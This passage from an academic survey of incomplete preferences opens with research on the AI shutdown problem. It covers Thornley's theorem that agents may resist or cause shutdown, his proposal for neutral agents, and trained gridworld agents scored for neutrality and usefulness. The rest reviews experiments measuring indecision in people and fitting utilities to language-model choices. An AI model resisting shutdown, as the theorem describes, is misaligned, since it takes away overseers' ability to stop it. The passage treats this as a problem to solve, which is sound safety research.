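This dispute affects Thornley's proposal for building AI agents that don't resist shutdown. The proposal responds to a theorem he published in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains and criticises. The theorem concerns an agent that can influence how likely someone is to press its shutdown button. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes transitivity and backward induction, among other things, but not completeness, so its conclusion doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference either way.

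Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers doing more of its task in five minutes to doing less, but has no preference between shutting down after five minutes and shutting down after ten. Indifference would not be enough, because any small benefit from running longer would give an indifferent agent a reason to resist shutdown.

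If such an agent completed its preferences, it could again have a reason to resist shutdown, so Wentworth and Lorell see their argument as a threat to the proposal. Thornley admits that the agent may not protect the gaps in its preferences that make it safe. If it can't rank two histories, it has no obvious reason to object to coming to prefer one of them.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026, as Thorstad describes. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays their shutdown. The researchers give them two scores:

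Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most coins it could expect at length l)

Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's history has length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if both are equally likely, about 0.47 if one occurs 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if the same one always occurs. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

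Thorstad thinks the agent gives up too much for this safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short history or 100 in a long one. A conventional agent delays its shutdown and collects 100. A neutral agent that does as well as possible at each length gets 50.5 on average, yet its usefulness score is perfect. We can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the long history. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A defender can also reply that some loss is unavoidable, because the aim is to prevent an agent from always delaying its shutdown for more coins.

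Thorstad also doubts the theorem shows that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter most. If people ask an agent to shut down because it is about to cause a catastrophe, their request is evidence that carrying on would be bad. An agent that cares about what people want may also object to ignoring the request, whereas Thornley assumes the agent is indifferent to whether it tampers with the button, as long as the results are the same. Thorstad's objection is reasonable, but it relies on the agent having learned to care about people's wishes or the harm it might do, and designers want a reliable way to shut an agent down partly in case it hasn't learned this.

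*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) uses incomplete preferences mainly to describe the human. An AI assistant learns a person's preferences by observing her choices. If she has to choose between options she finds incomparable, her choices may vary. An assistant that assumes her preferences are complete may mistake this variation for irrationality, which could make it less willing to defer to her. The paper concludes that the assistant's model of her must allow for incomparability.

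Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the rest of the task. This doesn't require incomplete preferences, since a ranking can put obedience first and still compare every pair of options. But it violates continuity. As *Money-Pump Arguments* describes, an agent that values one thing infinitely more than another will give up any amount of the second for a tiny increase in the chance of the first. An assistant with this ranking might abandon useful work to very slightly increase the chance that it would obey.

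## Measuring incompleteness with buying and selling prices

We can use prices to measure the gaps in someone's ranking, which we learn little about by watching her choose between two options. We raise a sum of money in small steps and see where she stops preferring a gamble to the money and where she starts preferring the money. These two sums are the same if her preferences are complete; otherwise, the difference between them measures the gap.

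The earlier game-show contestant has two utility functions, which give $50 a utility of 0.4 and 0.6. If each function is linear from $0 to $50 and from $50 to $100, a 50 per cent chance of $100 is as good as $58.33 under the 0.4 function and $41.67 under the 0.6 function. She finds the gamble at least as good as any sum up to $41.67, and any sum from $58.33 upwards at least as good as the gamble. She can't compare it with the sums in between. $41.67 and $58.33 are the gamble's lower and upper certainty equivalents.

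If she trades only for something at least as good as what she has, she will pay at most $41.67 for the gamble and, if she owns it, sell it for no less than $58.33. Her buying and selling prices then mark the ends of the range. This requires something like Bewley's inertia, because if she picks arbitrarily between incomparable options, she might buy at $50 or sell at $45, and the prices will not show where the range ends.

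### Two functions and two tests

Chambers and colleagues extend this idea from sure sums to any pair of acts. An act is a list of payoffs, one for each state of the world, so (0, 2) pays nothing in the first state and $2 in the second. For two acts f and g, they define two "translation functions":

t(f, g) = the largest β for which f − β ≽ g

b(f, g) = the largest β for which g ≽ f + β

Here f − β is the act f with β subtracted from the payoff in every state. So t is the most she would pay to have f instead of g, and b is the largest bonus we could add to f with g still at least as good. Either can be negative. If t is −0.5, for example, she finds f at least as good as g only if we add at least 50 cents to f's payoff in every state.

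The functions require a ranking that is transitive and continuous and that puts more money above less, but they don't require completeness or independence. She finds f at least as good as g exactly when t is zero or more, and g at least as good as f exactly when b is zero or more. This gives two tests:

- f and g are comparable if and only if t(f, g) × b(f, g) ≤ 0.
- The ranking is complete if and only if t(f, g) + b(f, g) = 0 for every pair of acts.

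The tests work because t + b can never be positive. By definition, she finds f − t at least as good as g, and g at least as good as f + b. By transitivity, she finds f − t at least as good as f + b, so f + b can't pay more than f − t. Therefore t and b are never both positive, and their product is positive only when both are negative, which means that neither act is at least as good as the other.

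In an example from Chambers and colleagues, someone owns the act (1, 1), a sure dollar, and states her prices for two others.

| Act compared with (1, 1) | t | b | t × b | t + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

She would accept (0, 2) in place of her dollar only if 50 cents were added to it in each state. She would find her dollar at least as good as (0, 2) only if 50 cents were taken off (0, 2) in each state. The two acts are therefore incomparable for her.

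She prefers (2, 0) to her dollar, but t + b isn't zero here either, so her preferences must have a gap nearby. If we take 25 cents off (2, 0) in each state, she can't compare the result with the dollar. The completeness test can therefore reveal a gap even when the two acts themselves are comparable.

The sum also measures the width of the gap. The gap is widest for someone who ranks one act above another only when it pays at least as much in every state. She would need an extra dollar to accept (0, 2), and t + b would be −2. The person in the example is halfway between this extreme and completeness.

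Chambers and colleagues concede that data of this kind cannot falsify their basic axioms, because they can construct a ranking to fit the answers. Their claim is slightly too strong, since a positive t + b would contradict the axioms. But a subject who carelessly states low buying prices and high selling prices looks just like someone with incomplete preferences.

### Beliefs, tastes and both together

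Karni and Vierø use their method of separating tastes from beliefs to measure the incompleteness of each. Each measure is the width of the range in which the agent has no strict preference. For the first contestant and a 50 per cent chance of $100, the width for tastes is about $17. For the second contestant, who puts the chance of rain at 40 to 60 per cent, the width for beliefs is 20 percentage points.

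A third measure covers overall incompleteness. It is the width of the range of sure sums that the agent can't rank against a bet. The second contestant values money in proportion to its amount, so a bet that pays $100 if it rains is worth between $40 and $60 to her, and the width is $20.

Suppose a third contestant has the first one's tastes and the second one's beliefs. At worst, rain has a 40 per cent chance and the 0.6 function is right, which makes the bet worth $33.33. At best, rain has a 60 per cent chance and the 0.4 function is right, which makes it worth $66.67. The overall width is about $33, less than the $37 we would get by adding $20 for beliefs to $17 for tastes. The two widths can't simply be added because the $17 is the width for a 50 per cent lottery, while the ends of the overall range come from lotteries with chances of 40 and 60 per cent.

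Small bets largely remove the effect of tastes, because people with smooth utility functions are nearly neutral towards risk when very little is at stake. Karni and Vierø show that as the stakes shrink, the overall width divided by the stakes approaches the width of the range of beliefs.

### A scheme that rewards honest ranges

If an experimenter just asks for a range, the subject has no particular reason to report it accurately. Karni and Vierø therefore propose a scheme that rewards accurate reports. It could work as follows for the second contestant and her bet on rain.

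1. She reports two sums, a lower one and an upper one.
2. The experimenter draws a sum at random between $0 and $100.
3. If the draw is no higher than her lower sum, she gets the bet. If it is at least as high as her upper sum, she gets the amount drawn.
4. If the draw falls between her two sums, she may choose between the bet and the amount drawn, but a small fee comes off whichever she takes. Suppose it is ten cents.
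5. The experimenter pays her once they know whether it rained.

The scheme assumes that before she chooses in step 4, she receives a signal that gives the bet a definite value within her range. The signal might be outside information or only a subconscious impulse. Suppose that all values from $40 to $60 are equally likely.

If she reports too wide a range, she risks paying for a choice she doesn't need. Suppose she gives $70 as her upper sum and the draw is $65. She already knows she prefers $65 to the bet, so an honest report would have given her the full $65. Instead she gets $64.90. Similarly, if her lower sum is too low, she may have to pay to choose a bet that an honest report would have given her for free.

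If she reports too narrow a range, she gives up a choice that is worth more than the fee. Suppose she reports $50 as her upper sum and the draw is $52, so she gets $52. If she had reported $60, she could have waited for the signal and taken the bet whenever it turned out to be worth more than $52. On average, that would have given her $53.50 after the fee.

Karni and Vierø conclude that reporting her exact range is the best strategy whenever the fee is small enough. Their argument works for any particular draw, but the fee must be smaller the closer the draw is to the edge of her range. If the draw is $59, there is only a one in twenty chance that the signal will favour the bet, so waiting is worth about 2.5 cents and she would rather take the $59 than pay ten cents to wait. With a ten-cent fee, her best report is roughly $42 to $58. The error shrinks with the fee, so the scheme can still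 measure her range as precisely as we like.

The assumption about signals is a more serious limitation. Someone who always values a bet at the bottom of her range gains nothing by waiting, so she will report $40 twice. Someone who already owns the bet and keeps it whenever she is in doubt will report $60 twice. Karni and Vierø count this as a strength, because people with a fixed rule for completing their preferences will not appear indecisive. But so a width of zero doesn't show that someone can compare the bet with every sum.

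A positive width is not conclusive evidence of incompleteness either. Suppose someone with complete preferences thinks rain is exactly 50 per cent likely but expects to see a weather forecast before step 4. She has the same reason to pay for a later choice as someone who can't yet compare the options.

### Why a gap in prices does not settle the cause

Most researchers ask some people what they would pay for an object and others what they would accept for it. In a well-known 1990 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, the median selling price of a coffee mug was $7.12 and the median buying price was $2.87 (Charles-Cadogan, 2026, *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*). Economists call this gap the endowment effect. We would expect it if people can't rank a mug against the sums between those prices and refuse to trade when in doubt, but people with complete preferences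 can show the same gap.

The usual explanation for the gap between buying and selling prices is loss aversion: people give losses more weight than equal gains. A buyer counts the money as a loss, and a seller counts the mug as one. In the simplest version, if a mug is worth v and losses count λ times as much as gains, the buying price is v/λ and the selling price is v × λ. Someone who values a mug at $1.41 and has a λ of 1.41 will pay $1 for it and sell it for about $2. Charles-Cadogan derives a gap from loss aversion using axioms that include completeness, but lets the weight on losses vary with the size of the transaction.

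Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, instead derive the gap between buying and selling prices from caution. They take the cautious rule for lotteries, which uses the lowest of several certainty equivalents, and extend it to gains and losses of goods. Suppose someone is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. Caution leads her to value it at $1 when buying, so she pays at most $1, and at $2 when selling, so she asks for at least $2.

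Ines's buying and selling prices will differ only if she applies the cautious rule to changes in what she owns. When she applied it to whole gambles, gamble B was worth $2,843 to her whether she was giving it up or acquiring it, so the two prices would be the same.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that their agent's preferences are complete, because the agent settles every comparison cautiously. But someone who uses the same two valuations, and trades only when both favour it, will state the same prices. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to ask a different question, such as whether a person who owns no mug would rather be given a mug or a sum of money.

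| Explanation | Buys for up to | Sells for at least | Prefers money to a free mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences with inertia | $1 | $2 | above $2; no preference between $1 and $2 |
| Loss aversion | $1 | $2 | above $1.41 |
| Caution | $1 | $2 | above $1 |

Even this question may not reveal incomplete preferences, since someone who can't compare the mug with $1.50 might take the money out of caution.

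The evidence collected by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues counts against loss aversion as the main explanation for the gap between buying and selling prices. If loss aversion caused the gap, people with a larger gap should also be more reluctant to accept an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. Two studies found a mild relationship, but another study with four large representative samples found none. The gap is also larger for unfamiliar goods and disappears for tokens with a known cash value. It usually shrinks when people learn that the market price lies between typical buying and selling prices. These findings suggest that people are unsure what the goods are worth to them, which fits both caution and incomplete preferences.

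Even when incomplete preferences cause the gap, it may be narrower than the incomparable range. *Completing incomplete preferences* (Qiu, 2016) models a milder form of caution, in which every valuation counts but unfavourable ones count for more. Someone who thinks a mug is equally likely to be worth $1 or $2 might pay $1.38 for it and ask for $1.62 to sell it. Her valuations are a dollar apart, but the gap between her prices is only 24 cents.

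Uncertainty about what an object is worth can also produce a gap. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* describes an experiment in which the researchers set what the objects were worth to the subjects. The gap generally grew as they made this value more uncertain. A gap can appear even without uncertainty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe Weaver and Frederick's explanation, which is that people want to avoid a bad deal. Someone who values a mug at $3 and knows that shops charge $5 will pay no more than $3 but will not sell for less than $5.

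People may also misstate their prices out of habit, since anyone used to haggling knows to start low when buying and high when selling. The review *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* (1993) lists misrepresentation as a possible explanation for the gap between the two prices. Experimenters can remove the incentive to misstate by drawing the price at random, so that a person's answer determines only whether she trades, but the habit may remain.

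A selling price below the buying price is easier to interpret, because incomplete preferences can't explain a gap that makes t + b positive. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversed endowment effect in language models that reason before answering. The models' valuations may depend on whether the question is about buying or selling. The models may also do the opposite of being cautious and always use the most favourable valuation, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show would lead an agent to pay more for a mug than it would accept for one.

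## Experiments that let people decline to rank

A gap between someone's buying and selling prices is poor evidence of incomplete preferences because caution and loss aversion can also produce it. A more direct method is to offer people an extra answer, such as "I don't know which I prefer", and count how often they give it. Experimenters usually pay people according to their answers to give them a reason to think before answering. This means experimenters must decide what to give someone who declines to choose.

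### The payment problem

In 1985 Cohen, Jaffray and Said let people answer "I do not know" when comparing a gamble with a sure sum. The experimenter chose for anyone who gave that answer. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports that about 10 per cent of people were undecided.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to choose for anyone who says she cannot rank two options. Someone who finds them incomparable may well say so, but an indifferent person can say it too, since she is equally happy with either result. Someone who prefers the coin toss to either option has the strongest reason to say it.

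People with complete preferences may still have reason to randomize. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour might be almost hopeless, but tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever is in the urn. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can therefore prefer the toss to either bet, which economists call hedging. Other people may enjoy a gamble, or want to avoid blaming themselves for a bad choice.

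A liking for mixtures seems to be common. In one experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, about 70 per cent of people varied their answers when asked the same question several times. In another, between 50 and 75 per cent chose to randomize over a range of neighbouring questions. Either result could also come from incomplete preferences.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by attaching no consequences to the extra answer, but then people have less reason to use it carefully. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer let people say that they were "not sure", but also made them state a definite choice, which determined their pay. In that study, 87 per cent said at least once that they were not sure.

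### Paying to postpone

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had subjects choose between lotteries and sure sums, and let them pay a small amount to postpone a choice until a later session. Someone who prefers one option has no reason to pay for a delay, and neither does someone who is indifferent, because she would be just as happy taking either option now. Postponing also doesn't randomize between the options, so a wish to randomize can't explain it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and found that people were still risk-averse once the analysis allowed for incompleteness.

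The main rival explanation is that people want to keep their options open. Suppose someone is indifferent today between €10 and a lottery, but thinks she is equally likely to value the lottery at €8 or €12 next week. If she waits, she can take the €10 in the first case and the lottery in the second, for an average value of €11. She should therefore be willing to pay up to €1 to postpone the choice, even though her preferences today are complete.

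Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that postponing a choice is evidence of incompleteness only if we assume a link between incomplete preferences and a desire for flexibility. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people may postpone because their preferences are unstable or because they hope to learn something.

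Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used a similar method with headphones, and 35 per cent of their subjects paid to defer at least one choice. But in one of their two experiments, people received information about the headphones before making the deferred choice, so someone who only lacked facts had a good reason to wait.

### A coin toss between two urns

Cettolin and Riedl kept the coin toss but designed the questions so that an indifferent person would choose it at most once. Each subject picked a winning colour, red or black, then saw a list of 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. The first urn's known contents ran from 100 red balls to 100 black balls in steps of five. The second urn's contents, which a colleague had chosen and sealed, were unknown and stayed the same throughout. Drawing the winning colour from either urn paid €15. In each row, subjects could also tick "I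 am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for them.

The list is a series of small-improvement tests. Suppose someone's colour is red and she is indifferent when the known urn has 40 red balls. She should then prefer the known urn when it has 45. This holds even if she is averse to unknown odds and values the second urn by its worst case, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, because the urn still has a single value for her. If she instead follows Bewley's model and considers any chance of red from 33 to 47 per cent reasonable for the second urn, she can't rank the urns when the known chance is 35, 40 or 45 per cent. She may therefore tick the middle answer three times.

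Cettolin and Riedl ran three versions of their experiment, each with different subjects. They dropped anyone who chose a plainly inferior option in the first or last row, which removed 20 of the 55 people in the first version. The results were similar when they included the people they had dropped.

| Alternative to the known urn | People analysed | Ticked the middle answer at least twice |
|---|---|---|
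| Unknown urn, €15 prize | 35 | 48% |
| €7.50 for sure | 40 | 10% |
| Unknown urn, €20 prize | 38 | about 60% |

The second version tests for mistakes. If people tick the middle answer whenever two options are nearly equally good, they should tick it about as often when one option is a sure sum, but in that case they hardly ever ticked it. This also counts against regret as an explanation, since a person who uses the coin toss to escape regret should also use it when the alternative is €7.50.

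People may also have kept ticking the middle answer because they barely register the difference between a 40 and a 45 per cent chance. Cettolin and Riedl asked the same subjects to value 33 lotteries and estimated how strongly each person responded to changes in probability. Of the 17 people who had repeatedly ticked the middle answer in the first version, only three were insensitive enough for this to explain their answers.

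In the third version, the unknown urn's prize is €20. A person who considers chances from 33 to 47 per cent reasonable, and who values money in proportion to its amount, should value this urn at between €6.60 and €9.40. That is equivalent to a 44 to 63 per cent chance of €15, so she should now be unable to rank the two options when the chance of €15 is 45, 50, 55 or 60 per cent. As predicted, people ticked the middle answer significantly more often at 55 and 60 per cent. They also ticked it more often overall, 2.6 times on average compared with 2.1, but a difference that small could be due to chance in samples of this size.

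None of this rules out a preference for randomizing. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, tossing a coin between the unknown urn and one with known odds is worth only the average of the two, so it can't be better than choosing the better urn. But under some more general theories of complete preferences, the toss can be better than either urn.

The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate the two explanations. As Halevy and colleagues describe it, the experiment measured how much people would pay for the coin toss. Someone with complete preferences who keeps choosing the toss should generally prefer it to either urn, and so be willing to pay something for it, while someone who can't rank the urns has no such reason to pay.

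About half of the participants had shown the repeated pattern. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both explanations. So only about a quarter of all participants gave clear evidence of incompleteness. That share may be too high, because people who like the toss only very slightly might also refuse to pay for it in the price test, or too low, because the design misses anyone who can't rank the urns but picks one anyway.

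### Answers that train an algorithm

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to ensure that answering "I don't know" led to neither a coin toss nor a delayed choice. They asked 639 people online to compare bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One bet paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if not, and another paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if not. Each served as a reference bet in 25 comparisons. People could rank either bet higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them.

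The researchers told people that an algorithm would learn from their rankings which bets they liked, then choose for them between two other bets. The algorithm would ignore any comparison they answered with "I don't know". One version of the algorithm estimated each person's risk aversion and used the estimate to make the new choice. One in ten people would receive a bonus based on a decision in the experiment.

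This rule gives people a reason to report any preference they have, since that helps the algorithm, and to say "I don't know" rather than mislead it when they have none. But the incentive is weak, because one answer among fifty will rarely change what the algorithm chooses. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that someone with unusual beliefs about the algorithm might gain by answering untruthfully. To check this, they used two very different algorithms, and the share of "I don't know" answers was 2.6 per cent with one and 2.7 per cent with the other.

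Halevy and colleagues also object that someone who would most like a mixture of two bets cannot convey this to the algorithm. Saying "I don't know" does not get her a coin toss, but it may still be the answer that fits her best. The payment rule therefore removes the reward for a taste for randomizing but does not identify the people who have it.

39 per cent of people said "I don't know" at least once. They said it in 3.3 of the 50 comparisons on average, and the most undecided person said it in 17. The researchers first ran the experiment with 119 people, then repeated it with 382 new people and got nearly identical results.

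### Whether "I don't know" means incomparable

People clearly distinguished "I don't know" from "exactly the same". When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a bet with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. People also tended to say "the same" about bets with similar prizes and "I don't know" about bets with very different ones, as we would expect if incomparability comes from difficult trade-offs.

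The researchers gave 200 other people bets with missing information to check that people would use the answer when they had reason to. In the next table, x and y are unknown sums between $0 and $20.

| Bets compared | Prefer one | The same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Two pairs with prizes written as long sums involving x and y | 39–46% | 6–11% | 48–51% |

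In this group, 76 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, but the results show that this answer can mean several things. A person comparing "$14 or x" with "$14 or y" may have complete preferences and only lack a fact, and one who faces a long sum may not want to work it out. These explanations are less likely for the ordinary bets, which had simple numbers and no missing facts, though some people may still have given up on a comparison they could have made.

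Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether imprecise beliefs caused the incompleteness. About 47 per cent of people were unsure how likely a verb was. Of these, 43 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. In two further versions, with about 150 new people each, the researchers told people the probability, and 37 per cent still said "I don't know" at least once. The researchers concluded that most of the incompleteness comes from tastes, in this case from people not knowing how much risk they want to take.

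This is hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's second version, in which people compared known chances of €15 with a sure €7.50 and rarely ticked the middle answer more than once. If tastes for risk are imprecise, many people should have ticked it in several rows. The two experiments count different things, since a single "I don't know" in fifty comparisons puts a person in Nielsen and Rigotti's 39 per cent. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects also saw all their choices in order in one table, which may have made it easy to pick a single point to switch. Either difference might explain the conflict, but neither experiment tests this.

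### Gaps that people do not report

Nielsen and Rigotti's figure of 98 per cent counts everyone who said "I don't know" or reversed a preference at least once. To identify reversals, they also gave the same people all fifty comparisons as forced choices, with only the first two answers available. In 14 per cent of the comparisons where people expressed a strict preference when free to decline, they chose the other bet when forced. About 95 per cent of people did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti treat a reversal as a sign of incompleteness that the person may not be aware of.

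The figure is weak evidence because accidental errors would produce one almost as high. If someone has complete preferences but reverses her answer by accident in 7 per cent of comparisons, she has about a 96 per cent chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons. Such errors seem to be common in these data. When one bet paid more than the other whatever the word was, people failed to report a preference for it 11 per cent of the time.

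The better evidence is that people reversed themselves most often in the comparisons that other people had answered with "I don't know". The correlation was about 0.8 for both reference bets. This suggests some pairs are harder than others, but it doesn't show that the hard pairs are incomparable. People with complete preferences also make more errors when two options are nearly equal in value, and they may be more inclined to say "I don't know" about those pairs. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish the reversals from random variation in choice.

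### Choosing several options, or none

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gives subjects separate ways to express indifference and indecision. An expanded version from December 2024 compares subjects who had to choose with subjects who could postpone choosing. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked. Those in the free-choice group could instead answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, one menu was drawn at random for each subject, and their payment depended on their response to that menu.

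| First answer | What she receives at the end | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked every pair | one of them at random | £2.40 |
| Ticked some, and now takes one of those | the pair she takes | £2.40 |
| Ticked some, and now takes a different one | the pair she takes | £1.20 |
| Postponed | the pair she now picks | £2.10 |

People who are indifferent or who like randomizing can tick everything at no cost and get a random pair. They have no reason to give up 30 pence by postponing, so postponement is better evidence of incomparability here than a coin toss would be. People learned nothing more about the options before making a postponed choice, unlike in one of the headphone experiments. The options also involved no stated probabilities, so people couldn't have postponed because they were unsure of the odds.

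After excluding people who always ticked everything or always postponed, Gerasimou had 135 subjects in the free-choice group and 138 in the forced-choice group. Just over half of the free-choice group postponed at least once. They postponed 12 per cent of the time when a menu had two pairs and 4 per cent when it had four. They took longer to postpone when the menu was larger, which suggests they were considering the options rather than hurrying through the experiment.

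The penalty for changing one's mind creates another reason to postpone. Suppose someone thinks there is a chance q that she will later want a different pair and pay the £1.20 penalty to switch. Ticking a pair now costs her £1.20 × q on average, while postponing costs 30 pence, so postponing is cheaper if q is above a quarter. A person whose preferences are complete at every moment but change during the session may therefore still postpone.

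Gerasimou then looked for the rule that best explained each person's answers. He compared utility maximization with two rules for people who have incomplete preferences. Under one, a person ticks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpones if there is none. Under the other, she ticks any option that nothing else on the menu beats. He counted a rule as fitting if the person's answers departed from it by no more than the equivalent of five errors in 50 menus.

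In the free-choice group, 27 per cent of people best fitted the first of these two rules, 5 per cent the second and 22 per cent utility maximization. The rest fitted none of them closely enough. In the forced-choice group, where nobody could postpone, 44 per cent best fitted utility maximization and about 12 per cent the rule of ticking any unbeaten option. If an experiment doesn't allow postponing, someone who would postpone when two pairs are incomparable can therefore look like a utility maximizer or fit none of the rules closely.

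Under the rule with postponement, the answers also distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a person is indifferent between two pairs, she ticks both or neither whenever they appear together. If she can't compare them, she never ticks either when the other is available. Of the 37 people whose answers fitted this rule best, 30 had a ranking that included both.

These classifications were not very stable. When Gerasimou analysed the first and second halves of the session separately, only 15 of the 74 free-choice subjects whose choices had fitted some rule were best explained by the same rule in both halves and overall. Another 17 went from a rule with incomplete preferences to utility maximization. Some people may have worked out what they wanted as they went along, closing some of the gaps in their rankings.

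### What forcing a choice does to consistency

If people can't rank some options, forcing them to choose should make their choices less consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with headphones, and it also appeared in the two newer experiments.

Gerasimou measured each person's inconsistency by finding the complete ranking that best fitted her choices and adding up the remaining errors. If two pairs tied for best and she ticked only one, that counted as half an error. The average total was 5.4 errors in the forced-choice group and 4.4 in the free-choice group, ignoring the menus where people postponed. Only 4 per cent of the forced group were perfectly consistent, compared with 13 per cent of the free group. Of the 17 perfectly consistent people in the free group, 14 had postponed at least once.

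Part of this is automatic, because a person who skips some menus has fewer chances to contradict herself. Gerasimou therefore simulated 10,000 people for each real subject, who chose at random from the same menus that subject had chosen from. Almost none of them were perfectly consistent, so skipping menus can't make random choices look rational. But the simulation corrects only for the number of menus people skip, not for how hard those menus are. People probably skip the menus where they would make the most errors, which would improve their consistency even if their preferences were complete. The groups also took part at different times, with the free-choice sessions in September 2019 and the forced-choice ones in January 2020 and September 2021.

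Nielsen and Rigotti avoid that last problem because the same people answered both sets of questions. Choices violated transitivity 4.0 per cent of the time when people had to choose, compared with 1.7 per cent for the strict preferences they reported when they could decline. Including violations that involve a reported indifference raises the second figure to 3.3 per cent.

The violations were only loosely related to the comparisons that people declined to rank. When people were forced to choose, 29 per cent of the violations involved a comparison that the same person called a tie, or said she didn't know how to rank, when all four answers were available. But so did 22 per cent of the choices that satisfied transitivity. Forcing a choice makes people somewhat less consistent, but most of the inconsistency in simple comparisons like these must have other causes.

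Forcing a choice may also make some people less careful. Gerasimou's forced-choice subjects were more likely than those who could decline to tick pairs near the top of the list, as if they sometimes took the first acceptable one. They also ticked everything 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent for the other group, perhaps because this was their only way to avoid deciding.

### Ruling out hedging

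Halevy and colleagues test for incomplete preferences less directly. They work out what anyone with complete preferences could do in their experiment, even someone who likes to hedge, and look for subjects who do something else. The subjects see two shapes and can bet that the left or the right one is larger. Everyone would rather win, so tastes don't matter and any difficulty in choosing comes from beliefs about which shape is larger.

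For each of two bets, a person reports a range of winning chances. The experimenter then draws a chance at random. If it is above her range, she gets a lottery with that chance of winning the same prize, and if it is below, she gets the bet. If it falls within her range, a coin toss decides which she gets. She can also report a single number. In a separate question, she chooses between the two bets or mixes them in any proportion.

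Suppose she reports a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. Assuming her preferences are complete, we can check whether a liking for mixtures could explain this.

1. Her range for the left bet includes 54 per cent. So she finds a coin toss between the left bet and a 54 per cent lottery at least as good as the lottery itself.
2. The same is true of the right bet.
3. Someone who likes hedging should find an even mixture of these two coin tosses at least as good as the 54 per cent lottery too.
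4. Half of that mixture is an even chance of betting left or right, which wins 50 per cent of the time whichever shape is larger. The other half is the 54 per cent lottery. Overall, she wins 52 per cent of the time.
5. A 52 per cent chance of the prize is worse than a 54 per cent chance, which contradicts step 3.

So she could easily give these answers if she can't compare the bets with lotteries in that range, whereas neither hedging nor indifference explains them.

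Many of the choices that Halevy and colleagues observed fit ordinary expected utility, with a single probability for each shape. Those that did not almost always conflicted with the common theories that combine several probabilities with complete preferences, and often also with a very general class of theories that allow hedging. Many people gave such answers in some rounds but not in others. People tended to take longer when they reported a range, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

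Of these designs, this one most cleanly separates incomplete preferences from a taste for randomizing, but it does so by leaving tastes out, so it can't show whether the would-be musician's trouble choosing between law and music is real incomparability. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered an experiment on tastes that lets people defer some choices in a series of lists of lotteries. They planned to use the answers to test a representation with several utility and weight functions, like Karni and Zhou's, and to see whether people are undecided over a wider range when the same choices are presented as losses.

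## Fitting one utility scale to a language model's forced choices

Researchers who study the preferences of language models usually force a model to choose between two outcomes at a time, then look for a single utility scale that predicts its answers.

### The procedure

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent.

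1. Label two outcomes A and B, ask the language model which it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B".
2. Ask the same question ten times, because the model generates its answers partly at random.
3. Swap the two outcomes and ask again, in case the model favours a label or a position.
4. Calculate how often the model chose each outcome across both orders.
5. Find the utilities that best predict these frequencies.
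6. Choose new pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that have similar utilities so far and have appeared in few questions. Then repeat the process.

Step 5 needs a formula that turns utilities into choice frequencies. Mazeika and colleagues use one that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one answer to the next, with a normal distribution that has mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time, so

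P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The Bradley–Terry formula is simpler, because it gives each outcome just one number, u:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

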